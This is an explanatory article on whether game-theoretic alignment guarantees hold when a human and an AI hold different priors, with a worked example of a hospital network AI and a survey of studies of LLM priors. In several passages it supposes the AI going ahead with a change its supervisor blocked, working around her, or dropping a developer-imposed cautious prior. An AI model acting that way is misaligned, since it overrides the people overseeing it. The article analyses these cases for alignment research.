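# Game-theoretic guarantees of AI alignment when humans and AIs hold different priors

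## What does it mean for a human and an AI to share a prior?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with what people intend and value. Some alignment research treats the human and the AI as two players in game theory, the mathematical study of decision makers whose results depend on one another's choices. Researchers have proved that, under certain conditions, an AI will let a human switch it off, or that a human and an AI will reach nearly the same estimate of some quantity after exchanging enough messages. Many of these proofs use the common prior assumption, which says that both players start with the same probabilities for the possible facts and later differ only because they have seen different things. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) calls this a very strong assumption for alignment, since nobody can expect an AI to start with the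 same probabilities as every person it works with on every task.

### Updating on evidence

Suppose an AI that manages a hospital's computer network proposes a software change, and a human supervisor can approve or block it. The change is either safe or harmful, and these two possibilities are the states of the world. The supervisor's prior is the probability she gives each state before she sees any evidence. Say she gives harm a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9.

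She then runs the change on a copy of the network. Harmful changes fail this test 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time. Those two figures are likelihoods, the probabilities of the evidence in each state, and their ratio is 9. Bayes' rule gives her new odds:

odds of harm after the evidence = odds of harm before it × (probability of the evidence if harmful ÷ probability of the evidence if safe)

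If the change fails the test, her odds rise from 1:9 to 9:9, so her posterior, the probability she holds after updating, is 50%.

Her best choice also depends on the payoffs. Suppose approving a safe change is worth 1, approving a harmful one is worth −4, and blocking either is worth 0. Before the test, her expected payoff from approving is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, so she would approve. After the failure, it is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5, so she blocks the change.

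### Values, information and priors

Now suppose the AI, left to itself, would go ahead with the change after the failed test. It might do so for any of three different reasons.

The AI could have different values. If it also puts harm at 50% but counts a harmful change as a loss of only 0.5, its expected payoff from going ahead is 0.25.

The AI could instead have different information. Perhaps it shares the supervisor's values and started from the same 10% probability of harm, but has read a log showing that the test machine was broken. The failure then isn't evidence of harm, so the AI stays at 10%. Once it shows her the log, she returns to 10% and approves.

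The remaining possibility is that the AI has a different prior. It has the supervisor's values and has seen the same evidence, but it started at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The failed test raises its odds to 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, a probability of 8.3%. It therefore expects 11/12 − 4/12, or about 0.58, from going ahead.

In this last case there is no log to show. The supervisor's odds were eleven times the AI's before the test and still are after it, because the same likelihood ratio multiplied both. A second, independent failure would raise her probability to 90% and the AI's to 45%. Both would then block the change, so evidence can bring them to the same decision, but her odds would still be eleven times the AI's. The game theorist Aumann (1976) made the same distinction in *Agreeing to Disagree*, remarking that reconciling two people's probabilities makes sense as an indirect exchange of information,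 but not where the differences between their priors are "innate".

The example assumes that both players trust the test equally. If they do not, their disagreement about its reliability can also be expressed as a difference in priors, by expanding the set of states so that each one specifies whether the test is reliable.

It is hard to distinguish an AI's priors from its values by observing its choices. An AI that shares the supervisor's 10% prior but counts a harmful change as a loss of 4/11 would make the same choices, whatever the tests showed, as the AI that starts at 1% and counts the loss as 4. In the statistician Leonard Savage's decision theory, both utilities and probabilities belong to the individual decision maker, and Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accepted utilities as personal but not probabilities. Alignment researchers,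 however, usually take the human's values as the AI's target. Her probabilities don't have that status, because she can be mistaken about whether a software change will bring down the network.

### Who knows what

The usual formal model, as Hanson (2006) describes it, has a set of states, a prior for each agent, and an information partition for each agent at each time. An information partition divides the states into groups, called cells, that the agent cannot tell apart. With the test result included, the hospital case has four states:

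| State | Supervisor's prior | AI's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, test fails | 9% | 0.9% |
| Harmful, test passes | 1% | 0.1% |
| Safe, test fails | 9% | 9.9% |
| Safe, test passes | 81% | 89.1% |

If only the AI has seen the result, its partition has two cells, one with both "fails" states and one with both "passes" states. The supervisor's partition has a single cell with all four states. When the AI tells her the result, her partition becomes the same as the AI's. To find a posterior, each of them takes the cell that contains the true state and calculates the share of its probability that belongs to harm. This is 9 out of 18, or 50%, for the supervisor and 0.9 out of 10.8, or 8.3%, for the AI. Their posteriors differ even though their partitions now match, because the two columns of the table differ.

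Partitions also let us describe what the players know about each other. A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives at class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. When one student says so aloud, the instructor's lateness becomes common knowledge, although nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

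Aumann gave a small example in which the difference between mutual and common knowledge matters for probabilities. There are four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and an event happens in states 1 and 4. One person can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and the other can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. The true state is 1. The first person gives the event probability 1/2, the second gives it 1/3, and each can work out the other's figure. But the second person cannot rule out state 3, where the first person could not tell 3 from 4 and so would not know whether the second person's figure was 1/3 or 1. The figure of 1/3 is therefore mutual knowledge but not common knowledge. In general, an event is common knowledge when it includes every state that can be reached from the true one by moving repeatedly between states that at least one of the two people cannot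 tell apart. Here, state 4 can be reached from state 1 through state 3, and the second person's figure is different in state 4.

These two people share a prior and know each other's probabilities, yet they still disagree. Aumann's theorem implies that they could not disagree if both probabilities were common knowledge.

### Games of incomplete information

So far the supervisor has only had to weigh facts about the software. If the AI may have aims of its own, she also has to consider what it has seen and what it wants. The AI has to consider what she thinks about it, and what she thinks it thinks about her. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, illustrated this regress with two firms that compete on price, where neither knows the other's costs or how much the other knows about its own. A full description of the problem needs a probability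 distribution over the rival's payoffs, then a distribution over the rival's possible distributions, and so on.

Harsanyi replaced the whole tower with one imaginary lottery. Before play begins, nature draws a type for each player. A player's type sums up everything private about that player: payoffs, information, and beliefs about the others. All the players know the distribution from which nature draws. Each then learns its own type and nothing more, and works out how likely the others' types are by conditioning the known distribution on its own. In symbols, if *c* stands for types and *R\** for the distribution behind the lottery, the beliefs of every player *i* must satisfy

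*R<sub>i</sub>*(others' types | *c<sub>i</sub>*) = *R\**(others' types | *c<sub>i</sub>*)

The left side is what player *i* believes, and the right side is what the lottery implies. Harsanyi called beliefs "consistent" if they meet this condition. The condition is the common prior assumption applied to games, which is why economists also call the assumption the Harsanyi doctrine.

The supervisor and the AI with the 1% prior fail the condition if the state of the software counts as part of what nature draws. The supervisor has no private information before she hears the test result, so any lottery that fits her beliefs must have the probabilities in her column of the table. Under that lottery, an AI that has seen a failure would assign a 50% probability to harm. This AI assigns 8.3%, so no single lottery fits both it and the supervisor.

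Players with different priors can still play a game, however. Harsanyi noted that another version of the lottery, suggested by the economist Reinhard Selten, extends to players whose beliefs are inconsistent. Such games can also have equilibria, which are sets of strategies, one for each player, such that no player expects to gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. When priors differ, each player forms that expectation with its own prior. But theorems that need a single distribution may not hold.

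### What a guarantee is, and where a common prior enters

A game-theoretic alignment guarantee is a proof that, under stated assumptions, the AI's behaviour or the human's outcome meets some standard. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys many such results for language models. In one, two versions of a model compete to produce the answers that people prefer. At equilibrium, the resulting model wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival in the class, provided that training omits the penalty often added to keep a model close to its starting point. This guarantee concerns how people rank answers and does not require either player to have beliefs about hidden facts.

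The guarantees that matter here do involve such opinions. Deference guarantees give conditions under which an AI lets a human overrule it or switch it off. Agreement results bound how many messages two players must exchange before their estimates are close. Work on persuasion concerns how far one party can steer another's decision by choosing what evidence the other sees. Competition theorems give conditions under which a human who hears from several AI systems with different aims does about as well as she would with one that shares her aims. Disclosure theorems identify when an AI that can withhold evidence but cannot lie will end up revealing what it knows.

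A guarantee uses a common prior if some step of its proof substitutes one player's expectation for another's. Suppose someone wants to show that the AI will accept the supervisor's decision to block a change after a failed test. They might argue that she blocks the change because she expects less than 0 from it, and that the AI, which has the same values and has seen the same evidence, must expect less than 0 too and so has no reason to get around her. The step from her expectation to the AI's is valid if they share a prior, but it fails with the priors in the table, where she expects −1.5 and the AI expects +0.58.

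A step that relies on a common prior is easy to miss, because a proof that assumes one usually has only one symbol for probability. Aumann's proof, for example, uses *p* for both people. Nayebi finds the assumption in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model in which a human and a robot both earn the human's reward but the robot does not know at first what that reward is. The model assumes a common prior implicitly, because the environment draws the starting state from one distribution that both agents share. A practical way to check for the assumption is to label every expectation in a proof with a player's name and see whether each line still follows from the one before.

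### Whose prior should judge the result?

Once each expectation is labeled with its probability distribution, the conclusion must be labeled too. "The human does better with this AI than without it" is a claim about an expected payoff, which could be calculated under at least three different distributions.

One way to judge a guarantee is by the human's prior. This is the natural standard when she is deciding whether to install the AI, since she can only go by what she believes. But if her prior is badly wrong, the guarantee can hold and she can still lose out in practice.

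The AI's prior is the one that predicts its behaviour. A proof that an AI will defer to its supervisor must therefore show that deferring is the AI's best choice under its own prior, whatever the supervisor believes. Harsanyi defines a player's subjective probabilities by the player's choices, so an AI has a prior to the extent that its choices fit one, even if it has no beliefs in any richer sense.

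The third standard is the true frequencies, which Harsanyi describes as the long-run rates that an independent observer, such as an umpire, would record. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so that events it gives a 10% chance happen a tenth of the time. The true frequencies show what will actually happen to the supervisor over many decisions, but counting them requires a class of similar cases, and it may be that neither player knows them when making a decision.

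In the hospital case, the three standards can give different results. Blocking the change after a failed test avoids an expected loss of 1.5 under the supervisor's prior, but gives up an expected gain of 0.58 under the AI's prior. Under the true frequencies, blocking is better if more than one in 37 of the AI's proposed changes (about 2.7%) are harmful, and worse if fewer are. If the two players share a prior and that prior is accurate, all three standards give the same number, so there is no need to specify which one a theorem uses.

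## Why do game theorists assume a common prior, and should they?

Harsanyi's lottery gave economists games they could solve. He also allowed for players with inconsistent beliefs, but few economists did the same. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, observed that work on auctions, bargaining, insurance and securities trading nearly always assumed a common prior, often implicitly.

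### What the assumption makes it possible to prove

Aumann wanted to know why rational players would end up in the kind of equilibrium defined above, called a Nash equilibrium, when it isn't obvious why any of them should expect the others to play their parts. He showed that if each player maximizes its expected payoff given its own information, and this is common knowledge, their actions follow a correlated equilibrium. Imagine a mediator who draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player expects to gain by disobeying.

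Aumann illustrated this with the following game, where the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Bottom | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the mediator never picks the bottom right cell and picks each of the other three with probability 1/3. A row player who hears "Top" infers that the column player is equally likely to go Left or Right, so Top yields 4 on average and Bottom 3.5. A row player who hears "Bottom" knows that the column player will go Left, so Bottom yields 7 and Top 6. The same reasoning applies to the column player. Each player expects 5, compared with 4⅔ in the Nash equilibrium where both randomize independently.

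Aumann's theorem yields a correlated equilibrium without a mediator. He included the players' own actions in the description of each state. A rational player's action is then at least as good as any alternative, given the player's cell of the partition. Multiplying each of these inequalities by the prior probability of its cell and adding them up gives exactly the condition for a correlated equilibrium. But each player's sum uses that player's own prior, so a single distribution works for every player only if the priors are the same.

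To show what can happen otherwise, Aumann used a game in which the column player loses whatever the row player wins:

| Row player's payoff | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Center | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

With a common prior, rational players choose Top and Left, and the row player wins 1. Without a common prior, both players might avoid those two actions, each believing it will win 9 with probability 2/3 and lose 9 with probability 1/3. Each then expects to gain 3, even though their payoffs always add up to zero. Neither player switches, because Top would give the row player only 2 and Left would give the column player only 2.

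A Nash equilibrium between two players does not require a common prior. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) proves that if two players know each other's payoffs, rationality and conjectures (their probabilities about what the other will do), then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Because I know these things about you, any action I think you might take must be a best reply to your conjecture about me. The payoffs can be what each player expects from a combination of actions, so the theorem would still apply if the hospital supervisor entered −1.5 for approving the change that failed its test and the AI entered +0.58.

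With three or more players, the theorem does need a common prior, as well as common knowledge of the conjectures. In Aumann and Brandenburger's counterexample, Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails. Rowena wants to match and Colin wants to differ. A third player, Matt, can take 2 for certain or a bet that pays 3 if they match and nothing if they don't. Everyone thinks Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to choose heads or tails. But Matt thinks they will match with probability 3/4, while Rowena and Colin each think the probability is 1/2. All of this is common knowledge. Matt takes the bet, which he values at 2.25. In a Nash equilibrium players choose independently, so the bet would be worth only 1.5 and he should refuse it. The two-player case covers a supervisor working with one AI, but not one who relies on several. Even if everyone agrees on how likely each AI is to misbehave,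 they may disagree on how likely the AIs are to misbehave together.

The other well-known result is the no-trade theorem, which Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman, 2003) states that traders who share a prior and care only about expected money can never have common knowledge that they all expect a strictly positive gain from a trade. If they did, the seller would expect a gain in every cell of its partition consistent with the common knowledge, so the seller's average gain across those cells would be positive, and so would the buyer's. But one side's gain is the other's loss, so under a single prior the two averages must add up to zero.

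Lipman shows how this fails when the priors differ. An asset is worth either 1 or 2. Its owner gives the low value a probability of 2/3 and so expects it to be worth 4/3, while a buyer gives the low value a probability of 1/3 and expects 5/3. Neither has any private information. At a price of 3/2, each expects to gain 1/6. Both know this, both know that the other knows it, and so on.

### The arguments for a common prior

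These results show that the assumption is useful, but not that it is true. Aumann defended it in 1987, and Morris argued against it in a 1995 review of the debate.

Aumann's main argument was that people who have always had the same information have "no rational basis" for holding different probabilities. This does not follow from Savage's theory of rational choice, whose axioms require a person's choices to be consistent with one another. A supervisor who starts at 10% and an AI that starts at 1% can both satisfy those axioms. Aumann accepted this, and described the common prior as the only part of his model that the Bayesian approach does not imply. He suggested that an extra axiom could add it to Savage's theory. Under this axiom, risk-averse people with the same information never bet against each other when their rationality is common knowledge. Anyone who thinks rational priors can differ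 will reject that axiom too.

Davis and Dixon-Luinenburg make a similar argument in *Common Priors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. They say it would be strange for rational beliefs to depend on seemingly arbitrary features of an agent's starting point. They may be right, but this doesn't settle whether the supervisor or the AI should change its prior. It also doesn't describe how people behave. In a blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson points out that people in laboratories and in ordinary life often expect a disagreement to persist even after they have told the other person about it, which Bayesians with a common prior would not do. So either people's priors differ or people are not Bayesians, and both possibilities are a problem for a guarantee about actual supervisors.

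Morris asked why economists let each person have their own utilities but not their own probabilities. Aumann answered that utilities express tastes, and nobody can sensibly ask an expert what tastes to have. People do ask experts about probabilities, and they criticize one another for wishful thinking. This is a good reason to treat probabilities as something a person can get wrong, but it doesn't show that people with the same evidence will have the same probabilities. Two people may both want an unbiased estimate and still disagree about which expert to trust or how much one failed test should count.

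Choices alone may not separate a person's utilities from their probabilities, as the hospital case showed, because only the product of the two affects what the person does. Hanson notes that a modeler can therefore give everyone the same prior and move all the disagreement into their utilities, although the reverse is just as easy. This wouldn't help with alignment, because if we redescribe the AI as having the supervisor's prior, it no longer shares her values, and a guarantee that assumes both a shared prior and shared values still does not apply.

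Another argument is that experience will bring priors together. Savage pointed out that after enough observations, all "reasonable" priors lead to similar conclusions. But this requires enough observations of the right kind before the decision, and a supervisor can't count on having them for a new type of software change.

Economists also worry about what they could still prove without the assumption. Larry Samuelson, whom Hellman quotes, wrote that different priors give a modeler so much freedom "as to be capable of generating virtually any outcome". Mailath and Samuelson (2019) complain in *Learning under Diverse World Views* that models with different priors impose "virtually no discipline" on how the players' beliefs relate to one another. Aumann's results on games without a common prior partly support this. In any two-player game without weakly dominated actions, suitable priors let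 both players expect a payoff as close as you like to the best they could get.

Morris disagreed that anything can happen when priors differ, and *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* follows him in looking for results that hold in that case. A modeler can, for example, specify how far apart the priors are or which events the players agree about. In any case, the worry is about the theory's convenience, whereas someone designing a safety guarantee has to deal with whatever priors the human and the AI really have. If almost any outcome is possible when those priors differ, that is a reason to be cautious about the guarantee.

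Aumann's last argument was that assuming a common prior lets economists isolate the effects of information, because it removes every other source of disagreement. This is reasonable for studying insurance markets, but less so when a difference in priors may itself cause an AI to work around its supervisor.

### What is a prior if there was no earlier stage?

The debate so far assumes that each player has a prior. The economist Faruk Gul questioned this in 1998, in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*. Gul considered two readings of Aumann's model and argued that neither supports Aumann's claim that equilibrium follows from the Bayesian view.

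On one reading, the states are just a notation for what the players believe now, including what they believe about each other. In the hospital case, there was a time when nobody had seen the test result, so it makes sense to ask what the AI believed then. But suppose the supervisor also thinks the AI might secretly want to keep the network unstable. A full model must include states in which it does, even if it has no such aim, because she considers them possible. The AI was never uncertain about its own aims, so its "prior" over those states does not describe anything it ever believed. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) quotes an earlier paper in which Gul wrote that "we do not know what it is that we would be accepting" if we accepted a common prior here.

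On the other reading, the earlier stage was real, and each player had probabilities for everything that would happen later, including its own choices. Gul called this "distinctively non-Bayesian", since in Savage's theory people have probabilities for states of the world and then choose their acts. Aumann had tried to answer this objection in advance in 1987. He said that the model describes the game from the point of view of an outside observer who doesn't know what the players will do, and that each player has to take that view too to work out what the others expect.

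Aumann replied to Gul the same year. According to *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, he restated the assumption as the idea that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". This motivates the assumption but leaves open how to compare the information of two players who never had the same information to begin with. Hédoin (2016) concludes in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* that Aumann's defence is purely formal.

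Bonanno and Nehring offered a better answer to Gul. They defined a common prior in terms of what the players believe now. Two players have a common prior if they do not "agree to disagree" on any aspect of their beliefs, where agreeing to disagree means that their views differ and are common knowledge. This definition does not require an earlier stage, which matters for AI because a human and a trained model never had such a stage.

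### Testing for a common prior with bets

We can state Bonanno and Nehring's condition in terms of bets. Suppose there are finitely many states, and let a bet be payments between the players that sum to zero in every state. The players' beliefs fit a common prior exactly when there is no bet for which it is common knowledge that every player expects to gain. One half of this result is the no-trade theorem, and the other is that such a bet exists whenever there is no common prior. Samet (1996), in *Common Priors and Markov Chains*, credits Morris, Feinberg, and Bonanno and Nehring with versions of this equivalence.

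After the failed test, the hospital case has two states left. The supervisor puts the probability of harm at 1/2, and the AI puts it at 1/12. Suppose the AI pays her 3 if the change is harmful, and she pays the AI 1 if it is safe. Both expect to gain: she expects 3/2 − 1/2 = 1, and the AI expects 11/12 − 3/12, or about 0.67. If all of this is common knowledge, including both probabilities, the bet proves that they have no common prior.

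In more complicated cases, a bet can reveal a disagreement that no single probability would. Bonanno and Nehring take an example from Gul in which one person knows whether it is raining and the other does not. The second person gives rain a probability of either 40% or 50%, and the first person thinks these two values are equally likely.

| State | Is it raining? | Second person's probability of rain | Payment |
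|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 40% | 0 |
| B | Yes | 50% | 0.22 |
| C | No | 40% | 0.20 |
| D | No | 50% | 0.02 |

Both people's probabilities are common knowledge only for events that are certain or impossible, so their beliefs don't violate Aumann's agreement theorem. However, the two people can bet against each other using a ticket that pays the amount in the last column. The first person values it at 0.11 whether or not it is raining, because that is the average payment in A and B and also in C and D. The second person values it at 0.12 in every state. If the first person sells the ticket to the second for 0.115, both expect to gain, and this is common knowledge. We can also show directly that no single prior fits both people's beliefs. The first person's beliefs make A as likely as B and C as likely as D, and the second person's make B as likely as D. All four states must therefore be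 equally likely, but then the second person could never put the probability of rain at 40%.

The general proof is geometric. The priors that fit a player's beliefs are the weighted averages of the beliefs it would have in its different cells, and they form a convex set. A common prior is a point in every player's set. If two players' sets share no point, a flat surface separates them, and its coefficients give the payments of the bet.

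Samet added another test, which starts with the supervisor's estimate of some quantity, then takes the AI's estimate of her estimate, then her estimate of that, and so on. The sequence always settles on one number, and there is a common prior exactly when, for every quantity, that number is the same whoever goes first. In the hospital case, the sequence stays at 50% if it begins with the supervisor, because the AI knows her probability, and at 8.3% if it begins with the AI.

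Neither test works if the players' beliefs are only partly known. Lipman proved that any finite number of layers of belief about belief is compatible with a common prior, as long as the players agree on which states are possible. The simplest version of his construction has four equally likely states. The asset is worth 1 in states L1 and L2, and 2 in states H1 and H2. The owner cannot tell L1, L2 and H1 apart, and the buyer cannot tell L1, H1 and H2 apart. If the true state is L1, the owner expects 4/3 and the buyer expects 5/3, as before, but now they share a prior and differ only in their information. The gains from trade are no longer common knowledge, because the owner thinks the state might be L2, where the buyer would know that the asset is worth only 1. By adding more copies of each state, Lipman could make this discrepancy first appear at as deep a layer of belief as he liked. So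 even if we asked a supervisor and an AI what they believe, what they think the other believes, and so on for a hundred rounds, we might still not know whether they have a common prior.

The test also has a mathematical limit. *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States* shows that with infinitely many states, players may agree to a trade after they receive their information even though they could not have agreed to it beforehand, unless the model meets a further technical condition.

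### How special is a common prior?

*Most games violate the common priors doctrine* (Nyarko, 2010) proves that the beliefs consistent with a common prior have measure zero among all the beliefs players could have, in the same sense that a line has no area.

Most combinations of beliefs can't come from a common prior, because describing the beliefs takes more numbers than describing the prior. If two players each have two possible types, each type needs one number for its beliefs, the probability that the other player is of a particular type. That makes four numbers in total. A common prior over the four combinations of types has only three free numbers, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The beliefs consistent with a common prior therefore form a three-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space. With ten players who have two types each, the beliefs take 10,220 numbers and the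 prior takes 1,023. As the number of players grows, the ratio of the second number to the first tends to zero.

Nyarko's result shows that a common prior will not come about by chance, so anyone who assumes one should be able to say what produces it. It does not show that real priors differ. Two people who pick a probability of rain at random will almost never pick the same number, but they always will if they both copy it from the same forecast. The result also doesn't distinguish between large and small violations. Two players whose priors differ by one part in a million count as inconsistent, just as the supervisor and the AI do.

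The result also depends on what the players can tell apart. Hellman and Samet (2012), in *How common are common priors?*, found that beliefs consistent with a common prior are rare for some information partitions, while for others all beliefs are consistent. They are rare in Aumann's four-state example, where one person can tell {1, 2} from {3, 4} and the other can tell {1, 2, 3} from {4}. If the second person could also tell state 1 from states 2 and 3, any beliefs would fit a common prior. The first person's beliefs would fix the ratios of state 1 to state 2 and of state 3 to state 4, and the second person's would fix the ratio of 2 to 3, which is compatible with any values of the other two.

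Lipman's construction leads to the result that beliefs with a common prior lie arbitrarily close to all others, which seems to contradict Nyarko's result. Both can be true, just as fractions take up no length on the number line but are close to every point on it. But Lipman's measure of closeness depends on only finitely many layers of belief, and he had reservations about it himself.

### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

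*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) argues that rational agents should have a common prior if they agree about where their priors came from. If you learned that your firm belief that fleas sing came from an experiment on your brain, you would probably give it up. Hanson turned this intuition into a formal condition.

He gave each agent a "pre-prior", which covers both ordinary events and the question of which priors the agents will end up with. It represents what the agent would think about the process that assigns priors if it did not yet know the outcome. An agent is "pre-rational" if its prior agrees with its pre-prior once it learns who received which prior:

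*q<sub>i</sub>*(event | everyone's priors) = *p<sub>i</sub>*(event)

Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is agent *i*'s pre-prior and *p<sub>i</sub>* is its prior. The right side contains only agent *i*'s own prior, so once the agent takes that prior into account, the other agents' priors must provide no further information about the event. The condition also implies that if swapping two agents' priors would not change how likely an event is, those priors must give the event the same probability.

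Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite or infinite. To be pre-rational, each must believe that his own prior would have favoured a finite universe only if one were more likely, and that the other's prior did not track the truth in this way. They can't believe this if they think their priors differ because of their genes, since both inherited their genes by the same process, which has nothing to do with the size of the universe. The same argument applies to a woman who inherited a gene for optimism that her brother did not.

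An AI's prior comes from training, and whether a difference in priors meets Hanson's condition depends on which part of training produced it. Suppose a developer trains two copies of the hospital AI that differ only in their starting random numbers, and one copy estimates a 1% chance of harm while the other estimates 3%. The random numbers have nothing to do with hospital software and could just as easily have been swapped between the copies. So, like the siblings, the two copies cannot both be pre-rational and keep their different estimates.

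The training data are different, because if software changes were more dangerous, the data would probably contain more reports of failed networks, and the AI would have started with a higher estimate. So it can reasonably think that its prior reflects the real risk. But pre-rationality also requires it to think that the supervisor's 10% adds nothing to its own 1%. That is hard to accept if she has worked with this network for years, since a more dangerous network would have made her more pessimistic too. In the abstract of his 1987 paper, Aumann said that "information" could include a person's experience, upbringing and genetic makeup. If so, training data are information too, and the AI's 1% and her 10% are both posteriors. Each should then treat the other's number as evidence, even though neither can show the other the evidence behind their own number, as the AI could with a log.

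Rewards during training are closer to the flea experiment. If the developer rewarded the AI whenever a human approved its changes, its estimate of harm might have fallen regardless of how harmful the changes were. A pre-rational AI that knew this would correct its estimate upwards. But the same reasoning could remove a safety measure. Suppose the developer had trained the AI to start with an estimate of 30% so that it would be cautious. If the AI learned that this figure reflected the developer's policy and not the hospital's record, pre-rationality would require it to abandon the figure.

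Hanson did not assume that the pre-priors are common, so the supervisor and the AI can still disagree about the training itself. She may think the 1% comes from the rewards, while the AI thinks it comes from the data. That is the kind of "origin dispute" in his title, and it lets them keep different priors without either being irrational. The argument is also about what rational agents should believe, and an AI may not reason that way. Even a sympathetic forum post, *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, says the argument is "not clearly right". An alignment proof that relied on it would have to show that the AI corrects for its own origins and agrees with its supervisor about what they were.

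## Do people and AI models start from different beliefs?

Nyarko's result showed that a common prior does not arise by chance, so something has to produce it. For a language model, an AI system that learns to predict text, the obvious candidate is the training data. People wrote most of that text, so the model might have learned their beliefs too. Researchers have checked this by asking people and models the same questions.

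### Asking for a probability

The simplest way to compare the beliefs of people and AI models is to ask for them directly. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) repeated a 2019 psychology experiment with two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The question was how likely it is that a man is a pilot if he and a woman work for the same airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. They compared 840 responses from each model with the answers of 348 people, and both models gave higher probabilities than people did.

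The gap between people's answers and the models' depends on the subject. When the pair were a doctor and a nurse, GPT-4o's median answer was 73%, close to people's, and Claude's was lower, at 67%. No single correction would make either model's answers match people's on both questions.

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of questions, with 210 everyday inferences, such as how likely it is that traffic was worse than usual if there was an accident on the highway. Between 25 and 30 people rated each inference from 0 to 100, and eight models rated each one 30 times. The models agreed with people about outcomes that people considered very likely or very unlikely. They agreed less about outcomes in between, because they rarely gave middling ratings. Random noise in the human ratings doesn't explain this, since a fresh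 group of people gave almost the same average ratings (a correlation of 0.98). Disagreement about middling cases can affect decisions. The hospital supervisor should approve a change if the probability of harm is below 20% and block it otherwise, so she and an AI could agree about all the near-certain cases and still disagree about what to do in the others.

People also disagreed with one another. They never closely agreed that an inference was moderately likely. So even a model that matched the median person would have different beliefs from many of the people it worked with.

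An AI might not need to share a person's prior if it could predict that prior. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) tested whether models could reproduce people's starting beliefs. The models' distributions differed significantly from the human ones in 10 of 12 comparisons, and the highest correlation between a model and people was 0.31.

### Inferring a prior from a chain of answers

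A model may interpret evidence using different beliefs from those it states when asked directly. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used a less direct method that psychologists had developed for people. They told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. They then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked again. They ran 100 of these chains for 12 rounds each. After a few rounds, the starting age no longer affects the predictions, and they settle into a stable distribution, which is the model's prior if it reasons as a Bayesian.

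The hospital case shows why, using the AI that starts with a 1% probability of harm. The AI sees a test result drawn for a harmful change and answers "harmful" or "safe" at random, with the probabilities in its posterior. It then sees a test result drawn for whichever kind of change it named, and the process repeats. After a "harmful" answer, the next answer is "harmful" 7.5% of the time. After a "safe" answer, it is "harmful" 0.93% of the time. The only long-run share of "harmful" answers that fits both rates is 1%, which is the AI's prior.

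Zhu and Griffiths ran the method on six everyday quantities, including lifespans, film revenues and cake baking times. GPT-4's most common values matched those of people, although the researchers had to compare the distributions by eye because the human data existed only as charts. The clearest difference was in estimates of how long Pharaohs reigned. People overestimate this because they assume modern lifespans, and GPT-4 was more accurate. So an AI's prior doesn't always need correcting when it differs from a person's.

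The method works only if a model samples its answers from its posterior. If the hospital AI always named the more likely state, it would answer "safe" after every test, and the chain would wrongly suggest that the AI considered harm impossible. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) reused one of Zhu and Griffiths's tasks, estimating proportions, to tell which models sample and which give fixed answers. Some models do seem to give fixed answers. Kamath and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost exactly the same rating each time they repeated a question.

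### Do models update by Bayes' rule?

Researchers can test how a model updates its beliefs by asking for its prior and posterior and checking whether the posterior follows from the prior by Bayes' rule. *BASIL* (2025) takes this approach, as do Vitali and Banaji, who also asked for the likelihoods. In their hospital scenario, either the man or the woman had recently performed surgery. In at least 99% of runs, the models gave exactly zero as the share of nurses who perform surgery. This implies that the person who operated is the doctor, so the posterior should be 100% whatever the prior. Claude gave 100% in all 210 runs in which it had stated the likelihoods first, but its median answer was 95% when it was asked for them last. Question order also affected people, but less.

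Another test, which does not require likelihoods, is whether beliefs move in a predictable direction. A Bayesian expects new evidence to leave her belief unchanged on average. Before the supervisor tests a change, she expects an 18% chance of a failure, which would raise her probability of harm to 50%, and an 82% chance of a pass, which would lower it to 1.2%. The average, weighted by those chances, is 10%, where she started. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looked for violations of this rule in models' written reasoning, using a second model to rate how strongly each step expressed a belief. In 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject matter, the higher a belief started, the more it tended to rise. On forecasting questions, a belief that started 10 percentage points higher rose about 0.4 points more per step, and on questions from a debating forum about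 1 point more.

He and colleagues call this entrenchment, and they found that forecasts were less accurate where it was stronger. But the rule concerns what agents expect under their own priors. If only 2% of software changes are really harmful, the supervisor's probability will fall on average from 10% to 6.9%, even though she applies Bayes' rule correctly. A predictable shift can therefore come from a wrong prior as well as from faulty updating.

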